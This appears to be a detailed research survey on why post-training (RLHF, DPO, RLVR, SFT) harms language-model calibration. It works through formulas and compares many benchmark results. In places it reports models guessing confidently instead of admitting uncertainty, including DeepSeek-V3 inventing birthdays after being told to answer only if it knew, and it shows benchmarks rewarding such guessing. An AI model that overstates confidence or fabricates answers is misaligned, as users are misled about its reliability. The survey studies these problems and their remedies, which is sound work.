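The equivalence doesn't show that training will find these adjustments, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made any loss-reducing adjustment it can easily learn. Earlier work proves a weaker result, roughly that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments would do little to reduce the loss of somewhat larger networks after training.

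The assumption also fits how developers train language models. They watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People who train image classifiers often care about accuracy instead, and continue after the held-out loss has started to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this is why some image classifiers are severely overconfident.

Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model writes. It cannot change the probability of a finished answer directly, because it only ever chooses the next token. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning if the model writes a particular token next. The adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

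$$p(\text{token})\times\big[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g\big]$$

Suppose a model should become less confident that Paris is the capital of France, with the same $\tau=-0.44$ as before. The first token "Paris" always leads to that meaning, so its factor is 0.64. If "It's" leads there 80% of the time, its factor is 0.71. "London" never leads there, so its factor is 1. These factors are simple to calculate, but the model needs some internal estimate of $g$ from the first token onwards.

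The theory's main condition is that a base model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. If it can, it should be calibrated on meanings. The model doesn't need to identify the right answer to meet this condition, so a researcher can test the condition without an answer key.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated on meanings exactly when no adjustment of its confidence lowers the loss | Proved |
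| Training on text leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| If the model can track where its answer is heading, a small extra circuit can make the adjustment | Proved |
| Training can easily find such a circuit | Not proved |
| It is enough to predict the spread of answers from the question alone | Simplification, tested by experiment |

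The theory also implies that a base model should be calibrated on each subject it can tell apart, not just on an average in which opposite errors cancel. If a model were overconfident on history and underconfident on arithmetic, adjusting its confidence on history questions alone would lower its loss. This argument covers only the model's confidence in the meaning it gives the highest probability. It doesn't extend to the probabilities of all possible meanings at once, because the set of adjustments would be too large to learn.

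### Testing the theory on base and post-trained models

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR need not be, because those methods do not minimise log loss. Step-by-step reasoning may make even base models miscalibrated, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it.

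Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four question sets, which all require free-form answers, were GSM8K, the harder maths problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were selected to be difficult for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

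For each set, the researchers took up to 10,000 questions and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 1, with five solved examples in the prompt. The prompt called for a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or, for maths only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers extracted final answers from short and step-by-step responses with simple text processing. They used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to extract answers from full sentences and to identify trivia answers with the same meaning. With 50 samples, if the true semantic confidence is 0.7, the estimate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points.

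| Model and response style | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step by step | Calibration may fail | Underconfident on both maths sets |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | Calibration may fail | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained, step by step | Calibration may fail | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

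On OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration error of the Qwen3 models ranged from 0.006 to 0.963, depending on the model's size, its training and the response style. These figures come from a smoothed version of ECE, designed to behave much like ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whatever their size, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. On the free-form questions, a small model could be wrong much more often than a large one and still be well calibrated, because its confidence was correspondingly lower.

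#### Three versions of Mistral-7B

The post-trained models in these experiments received a chat template and explicit formatting instructions, so their prompts differed from those of the base models as well as their training. A smaller comparison gives better evidence about the training method. It used three versions of one model:

- Mistral-7B, the base model;
- a version with SFT only;
- a version with SFT followed by DPO.

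The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated, as the theory suggests, since SFT also minimises log loss. The SFT and DPO versions were both chat models, so the chat template is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But this is a single series of models, so it can't show that DPO always harms calibration or that SFT never does.

The theory applies to SFT only when the questions resemble the SFT training data. It doesn't explain why SFT alone can harm calibration, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues name SFT alongside RLHF as a stage that degrades it. In their preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, but the abstract of their conference paper refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". That phrase includes SFT as well as DPO, which doesn't use reinforcement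 learning.

#### Why step-by-step reasoning led to underconfidence

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident partly because the researchers scored the most common answer among 50, rather than a single answer. Suppose 25 solutions to a maths problem reach the right number and the other 25 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but semantic confidence is only 0.5. If the same thing happened on every problem, the model would have an accuracy of 100% at a confidence of 0.5. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often lacked a large share of the votes.

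One of those solutions picked at random would be right only half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 would be accurate for it. The same confidence is too low only for the answer chosen by the vote.

The theory explains why training on text doesn't remove this gap. Giving more probability to the most common answer would lower the loss, but to do this the model would have to favour, from the first token, the lines of reasoning that lead to that answer, before it has worked out what the answer is.

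#### Can a model predict its own answers?

To test this condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. They used GSM8K and the three response styles, giving 15 combinations of model and style.

The researchers sampled 50 responses from the original model for each training question and kept only the final answers. They then trained the adapter to produce those answers immediately, including the wrong ones. For step-by-step responses, the adapter had to give the final number without the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the adapter's predictions, which would be zero if the adapter had learned the distribution of answers perfectly.

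Models that predicted their own answers well were also well calibrated. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high in two cases, when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

This supports the theory, but 15 combinations from one model family and one question set are limited evidence. Most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, so reasoning might make answers hard to predict and harm calibration for a separate reason. The smallest model's result is more informative because its answers were hard to predict and poorly calibrated even without step-by-step reasoning.

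Even if the theory is right, it doesn't predict how badly calibrated a model will be when the theory's conditions aren't met, or whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. It also applies only to semantic confidence, not stated confidence.

### What reward training favours

An analysis of the reward itself helps explain why post-trained models tend towards overconfidence. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the starting model, $\pi(y)$ its probability in the trained model, and $r(y)$ its average reward. Reward training commonly maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

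$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\big)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

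Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor must make the probabilities add up to one, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the same derivation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory work from 2005 and 2007, and reports that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO aims at the same kind of optimum.

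#### A worked case

Return to the questions that a model cannot tell apart, where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The starting model is calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.60. Training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On any one question the reward is either 0 or 1, but the optimum depends on its average, as *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) sets out for noisy rewards in general. The average is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With $\beta=0.1$, the new odds are

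$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1}=1.5\times e^{2}\approx 11.1$$

The probability of A therefore rises to about 0.92, but A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model has become overconfident.

| Training | Probability of A | Accuracy of the most likely answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 60% | 52.0% | 0.673 |
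| β = 1 | 0.65 | 60% | 52.9% | 0.678 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 60% | 58.3% | 1.049 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 59.8% | 1.774 |

The starting model answers B, the worse bet, in 40% of samples, and reward training makes it do so less often. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one answer and no indication of confidence, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is.

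The KL penalty slows this change but doesn't preserve calibration. With $\beta=0.1$, moving to the optimum raises expected reward by 0.063 and the penalty by only 0.026. With no penalty, the best policy is to answer A every time.

Some training recipes also reset the reference, so that each round penalises distance from the latest model instead of the original. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), $k$ rounds that each reach their optimum are equivalent to a single round with penalty $\beta/k$. Two rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would bring the probability of A to 0.99. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but resets produced a higher true reward than a lower $\beta$ did. The true reward therefore also depends on the path that training takes.

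#### What the formula leaves open

The worked case assumes that the model cannot learn to tell the questions apart. If training improves its reasoning, its accuracy may rise with its confidence. The formula also describes the endpoint of training, which a real model may never reach.

Published results are broadly consistent with the prediction. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that SFT led to much better calibration than RLVR, though RLVR improved accuracy more. But a rise in confidence alone doesn't show that this mechanism caused it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note another possible cause in preference training, where reward models can score confident-sounding responses higher whether or not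 they are right. The formula applies to such a reward too, but it doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

Nor is overconfidence a necessary result of maximising reward. A reward can include a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best on average when the reported probability is the true one. Suppose the model gives an answer with a true chance $a$ of being right and states a confidence $q$. It receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that outcome. Its expected reward is

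$$a-\big[a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2\big]$$

This is highest at $q=a$, where it equals $a^2$. The model therefore does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and state the true chance that it is right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this approach, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and cites a proof that certain scoring rules encourage both accuracy and calibration. In the example with A and B, the best policy is to answer A and state 60%. But the model would still answer A in nearly every sample, so the extra reward would correct only its stated confidence and leave its semantic confidence too high.

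### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests reward guessing even when the model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance $a$ of being right, guessing earns $a$ points on average and declining earns none. The best policy is therefore to guess whenever $a$ is above zero, even if the question asks for the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about and the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

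In their paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, though it had been told to answer only if it knew.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may also favour a response with errors over an admission of ignorance. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to choose the guesser. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see this as part of a wider problem, since developers generally don't measure calibration at all.

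The reward formula shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a starting model says "I don't know" to half the questions from the worked case, answers A to 30% and B to 20%. The average reward is 0 for "I don't know", 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model says "I don't know" only 0.4% of the time.

#### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to subtract $c$ points for a wrong answer and leave "I don't know" at zero. An answer with a chance $a$ of being right then earns on average

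$$a-c(1-a)$$

This is positive only when $a>c/(1+c)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the grader sets $t=c/(1+c)$ and solves for the penalty:

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to a threshold of zero.

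On the questions where A is right 60% of the time, answering A earns 0.2 points on average at a threshold of 0.5, so the model should answer. At a threshold of 0.75, answering A loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline. In the example where the starting model declines half of the questions, this stricter penalty would raise that share to 99.9%.

Some exams for people already use such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks, with the threshold stated in each question's instructions, rather than creating more specialised tests. A model has what they call behavioural calibration if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Researchers could check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. If a model switched from answering to declining at the right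 threshold for every question, those thresholds would in effect show its confidence.

#### What the grading argument leaves unexplained

Guessing is different from overconfidence. A model can answer A on every question because the test rewards guessing, and still state a confidence of 60%. The grading argument explains why models answer when they are unsure, but not why their probabilities or stated confidence would be too high. It also doesn't show how much benchmarks that reward guessing influence a particular model's training.

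Better grading wouldn't make a calibrated base model truthful either. It may spread its probability almost evenly over all 365 possible birthdays, so a sampled answer will nearly always be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that models that predict text well should sometimes state falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. The later paper estimates that if 20% of arbitrary facts like birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong.

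These results don't make errors inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its outputs would no longer match the frequencies of ordinary text. A calibrated model can assign low confidence to a false answer and still give it, so the model also needs a way to decline when its confidence is low.

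A penalty for wrong answers can make a model favour one answer more strongly when it does answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the average scores of A and B are 0.2 and −0.2, twice as far apart as under right-or-wrong grading. At the same $\beta=0.1$, the reward formula gives A a 0.99 share of those answers instead of 0.92, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

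## Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on a subset of MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. Only the base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The diagrams covered only the start and end of post-training, so they couldn't show which stage had made calibration worse.

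In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta, to find which stage of training affects calibration. They used either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. They cut the two sets to the same size and trained for three passes through the data. They then measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia descriptions, and on MMLU.

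Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and tuning on Alpaca raised it more than tuning on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, one epoch of OpenAssistant slightly improved calibration, but further epochs undid the improvement. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of the training data matters, because Alpaca was generated from only 175 seed tasks and its responses are much alike. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights nearly stopped calibration from worsening, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 as training continued.

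They then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to its calibration. But they used LoRA for this stage too, so the result may reflect how little LoRA changes a model. In addition, the model's calibration had already worsened before RLHF.

### Separating the training from the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. Each post-trained model was tested once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its own chat template. The table gives the ECE in each condition.

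| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so post-training accounts for about five sixths of the total increase in ECE. The paper calls all of post-training "instruction tuning", and the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

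ECE rose in all six pairs. With the plain prompt, it rose by 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. In each family, it rose less for the larger model.

The paper describes its ECE and Brier scores as covering all four options, but they look like scores for the top answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time. If it had put all its probability on one option every time, its ECE would be 0.42 for the top answer, which matches the reported value, and 0.21 over all four options. Its reported Brier score of 0.416 is also higher than a score over all four options could be at that accuracy. This doesn't affect the direction of the result, but it matters when comparing the values with those from other papers.

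### Confidence in an answer shown as the model's own

Asking the models for their confidence gave the same ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn and recorded confidence as P(True), a stated percentage, or a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows ECE averaged over the six pairs.

| Confidence measure | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
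|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Post-training raised ECE for every pair and every measure. The template had a less consistent effect, and for P(True) it lowered ECE in three of the six models. The stated confidence values are so badly calibrated partly because three of the four options for each question are wrong, and the models expressed high confidence in those too.

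Normally, a model's answer appears in the assistant's turn of a conversation. To test whether this position affects confidence, the researchers moved the same answer into the user's turn and asked the model for its confidence again. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The researchers call this an ownership bias. Its size varied widely between models. With phrases, the difference in ECE was 0.44 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B.

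Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer in the model's own turn works as a sign of confidence, because a model normally gives an answer to which it assigned a high probability. The sign was misleading in this experiment because the researchers had put all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would not have chosen. Part of the gap could also come from wording, since the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

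The effect also appeared on GSM8K maths problems, TruthfulQA, and MMLU questions without listed options, where the average differences in ECE ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. It also appeared in GPT-5.2 on MMLU, with differences in ECE of 0.08 to 0.11.

The proposed remedy, which needs no training, is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident the model is. Subtracting the average differences from the chat-template values in the table suggests an ECE of about 0.19 for P(True), 0.43 for percentages and 0.24 for phrases. That would close half of the gap to the base models for P(True) and most of it for percentages, and the ECE for phrases would be lower than the base models'.

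Lower confidence is not necessarily more informative, though. Some wrong answers received up to 60% confidence when presented as the model's own but almost none when presented as the user's, and the remedy clearly helps with those. For other answers, confidence shifted in much the same way whether the answer was right or wrong, so the remedy may improve discrimination less than it improves ECE.

### Asking only about the chosen answer

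Post-training seems to harm the calibration of stated confidence less when researchers ask only about the answer the model chose. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) used this method with three pairs of models on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU, and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). The table shows ECE before and after post-training.

| Model | Confidence | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
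|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer probability | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stated | 0.353 → 0.228 | 0.408 → 0.298 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | Answer probability | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated | 0.108 → 0.119 | 0.366 → 0.354 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer probability | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.077 → 0.115 |
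| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

After post-training, the calibration of answer probabilities was worse in all nine cases, but the calibration of stated confidence was better in six. The base models often stated too little confidence. On ARC-Easy, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 49%, perhaps because base models are poor at following requests to state their confidence. The post-trained version was no more accurate but stated an average confidence of 90%, much closer to its actual accuracy.

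Post-training raised average stated confidence in all nine cases. This improves calibration when the base model understates its confidence in the answer it chose. But when researchers ask about every option, as in the ownership experiments, most of the extra confidence goes to wrong answers and ECE rises. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether a more confident model gives less varied explanations, sampling five for each chosen answer. After post-training, the explanations for a question shared more of their wording in all nine cases, but the variety of two-word sequences rose in some cases and fell in others. Both patterns held on CommonsenseQA when the researchers kept only questions where the base and post-trained versions chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length.

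Changes in the variety of explanations did not match changes in calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy, the explanations became more alike while stated confidence became better calibrated. Several explanations sampled from a post-trained model may still give less independent support for its answer than their number suggests. The measures of variety compare only wording, though, so they can miss explanations that make the same argument in different words.

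### Free-form facts

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 free-form questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many about obscure subjects. They used greedy decoding and took the length-normalised probability of the response as confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in every pair, from between 0.02 and 0.10 in the base models to between 0.26 and 0.40 in the post-trained versions.

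Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, whereas it had risen on MMLU. Some of the increase in ECE therefore comes from worse answers rather than higher confidence. But confidence also rose. The number of wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95 increased from between 38 and 104 for the base models to between 560 and 2,061 for the post-trained models.

Sampling more answers did little to expose these near-certain errors. When the researchers sampled ten new responses to the questions that had produced them, the post-trained models repeated the wrong answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, almost chance, for post-trained ones.

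In a separate test of three pairs, the researchers counted near-certain errors with and without the chat template:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

These counts don't support the paper's claim that most of the increase comes from the changed weights. The increase with the plain prompt was 51% of the full increase for Mistral, 15% for Llama and 34% for Qwen. The template accounts for the rest, a much larger share than in the MMLU comparison.

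One possible reason is that a chat template makes a model more likely to answer in full sentences, whose predictable words raise the length-normalised probability, as in the Sydney example. This cannot happen when the answer is a single letter. The count also includes only errors with confidence above a high threshold, so a modest rise in confidence can add many errors to it.

### Languages absent from the tuning data

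Confidence can also rise on material the tuning data didn't cover. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models with SFT alone, on instruction datasets mainly in widely used languages. They tested the models on two translated versions of MMLU, GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options). They measured confidence by scoring the text of each option and rescaling the scores to add up to one.

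Yoruba, a West African language, did not appear in the tuning data. On Yoruba questions, tuning raised the models' confidence but left their accuracy unchanged. The table shows ECE averaged over all the languages, for two of the tuning sets.

| Model and test | Base | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
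| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions were both Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX, one with each tuning set. Label smoothing, a change to the training targets, reduced the harm to calibration.

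### Results that point the other way

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat harm from post-training as an established pattern, and most comparisons on multiple-choice tests support them. The clearest contrary evidence comes from Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Intent classification means sorting a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" under one of a fixed list of labels. The researchers used 500 requests to voice assistants, with 60 possible labels, and let the models write out the label. Eight of their models had both a base and a post-trained version:

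| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.171 | 0.249 |

Calibration worsened in five pairs and improved in three. With only 500 requests, a small difference like the one for Llama 3.2 1B could be due to chance, but the improvements for the two larger Qwen models are too big to attribute to it.

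*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) gives a second contrary result, for models that take images as well as text. It tested versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL on questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning. It reports that average confidence and accuracy both rose, and that calibration improved on more of the datasets than it worsened on. The earlier versions had already learned to connect images to text, so they are not base models in quite the same sense.

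Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, began with a similar doubt but reached a conclusion closer to the usual view. They tested models from six families on five multiple-choice tests, measuring ECE for the top answer and static calibration error (SCE), which covers the confidence in every option. They calculated confidence from the summed scores of an option's tokens, its lowest-scoring token, or its letter.

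With summed scores, ECE fell after post-training in some cases, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible endings to a passage) and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions of MMLU. In those cases, SCE rose or hardly changed. With the lowest-scoring token, SCE fell by 1% to 6% in four cases. With answer letters, SCE rose for every model on every test.

Oh and Hwang conclude that post-training harms calibration when the analysis is strict enough. They prefer letters to the texts of the options because the texts often overlap, as with four masses that differ only in an exponent. But they chose this combination after seeing mixed results from the others. Their data show consistent harm under one reasonable measure, with exceptions under others.

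### Explaining the disagreement

How much post-training changes calibration depends partly on the model family. Oh and Hwang ranked the models by how much their calibration changed, and the order was almost the same on every test, with OLMo-7B at or near the top and Qwen2-72B at the bottom. They attribute the differences to each developer's data and algorithms. In the six-pair comparison, Gemma 3's calibration likewise worsened far more than Llama 3.1's.

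Model family can't explain why post-training improved the same model's calibration on one task and worsened it on another. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.173 to 0.066 on intent classification but rose from 0.044 to 0.213 on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on intent classification and got worse on MMLU. The task, or how confidence was measured, must also matter.

Scoring only the top answer can hide harm to calibration, as it did in some of Oh and Hwang's cases. But this doesn't explain the wider disagreement among the results, because top-answer ECE also increased in Proskurina and colleagues' answer-probability results and in the free-form comparison.

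Label length is a better explanation for the intent results. Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence as the product of a label's token probabilities, without adjusting for length, so longer labels tended to get lower confidence. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B must have been underconfident on many requests, because its ECE was 0.396, and overconfidence alone could give at most 0.312 for a model that was right 68.8% of the time. Higher confidence on those requests would be closer to the model's accuracy, although the published figures don't show whether this is also why the Qwen models improved.

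Post-training tends to raise confidence, and its effect on ECE depends on how well calibrated the base model was. Most improvements were in models whose base version was poorly calibrated: the three intent classifiers, Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX, and the models that were underconfident before post-training. A base model with an ECE near 0.05 can improve only slightly but can get much worse. One exception to this pattern is Llama 3.2 3B, which began with an ECE of 0.380 on intent classification and still got worse.

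Prompts also affect the absolute ECE values, which is another reason not to compare ECEs across papers. On MMLU with a plain prompt, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.066 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while Proskurina and colleagues measured 0.005 for the same model. ECE rose by about 0.05 after post-training in both papers.

Most of these comparisons involve short answers, and they may not carry over to models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a test of five Qwen3 models in which each model's base version supplied the confidence for the post-trained version's output. On every dataset, this worked worse than using agreement among the post-trained model's own answers. Good calibration on its own short answers doesn't ensure that a base model can reliably estimate confidence in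 another model's long solutions.

### Does supervised tuning alone do harm?

The theory of log loss suggests that SFT should harm calibration less than preference training does, and the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues was consistent with this. But SFT alone harmed calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and in the multilingual study.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration at successive training stages of one model, OLMo 2 7B, on TriviaQA. With confidence taken as the average token probability of the response, calibration worsened at each stage after the base model. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. The ECE of the model's stated confidence instead fell, from 0.300 after SFT to 0.227 after DPO and 0.205 after RLVR.

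The strongest result in favour of SFT comes from a different kind of training, studied in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). The paper compares SFT and DPO on identical data, starting from a version of Qwen3-4B that was already an assistant. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The SFT examples were the correct labels for tasks such as classifying news stories, so the model learned directly how often each kind of answer was right. The DPO setup was less natural, because the rejected response in each pair was an empty string for maths and trivia questions.

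This difference in data resolves much of the conflict. The log-loss argument applies to SFT only when the test questions resemble the training data, as they do when a model is fine-tuned on labelled answers to similar questions. Alpaca and OpenHermes consist of general requests and responses, so fitting them does not ensure good calibration on MMLU, especially in Yoruba. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration worsened as a model was trained repeatedly on a small instruction set, which is consistent with this explanation.

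SFT alone can therefore harm calibration, though it does not always. It is less clear whether preference training adds to the harm. It did in OLMo 2 and in the Mistral comparison, but not in Zhu and colleagues' LoRA run. Comparing finished models cannot resolve this, because developers change the data, the objective and the length of training between stages.

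## Training experiments: what causes overconfidence and what reduces it

Training experiments let researchers change one part of a model's training at a time. In several of them, reward training left a model's confidence close to 100% even on questions it often got wrong. Several methods bring average confidence down towards accuracy, but fewer of them make a model less confident specifically in its wrong answers.

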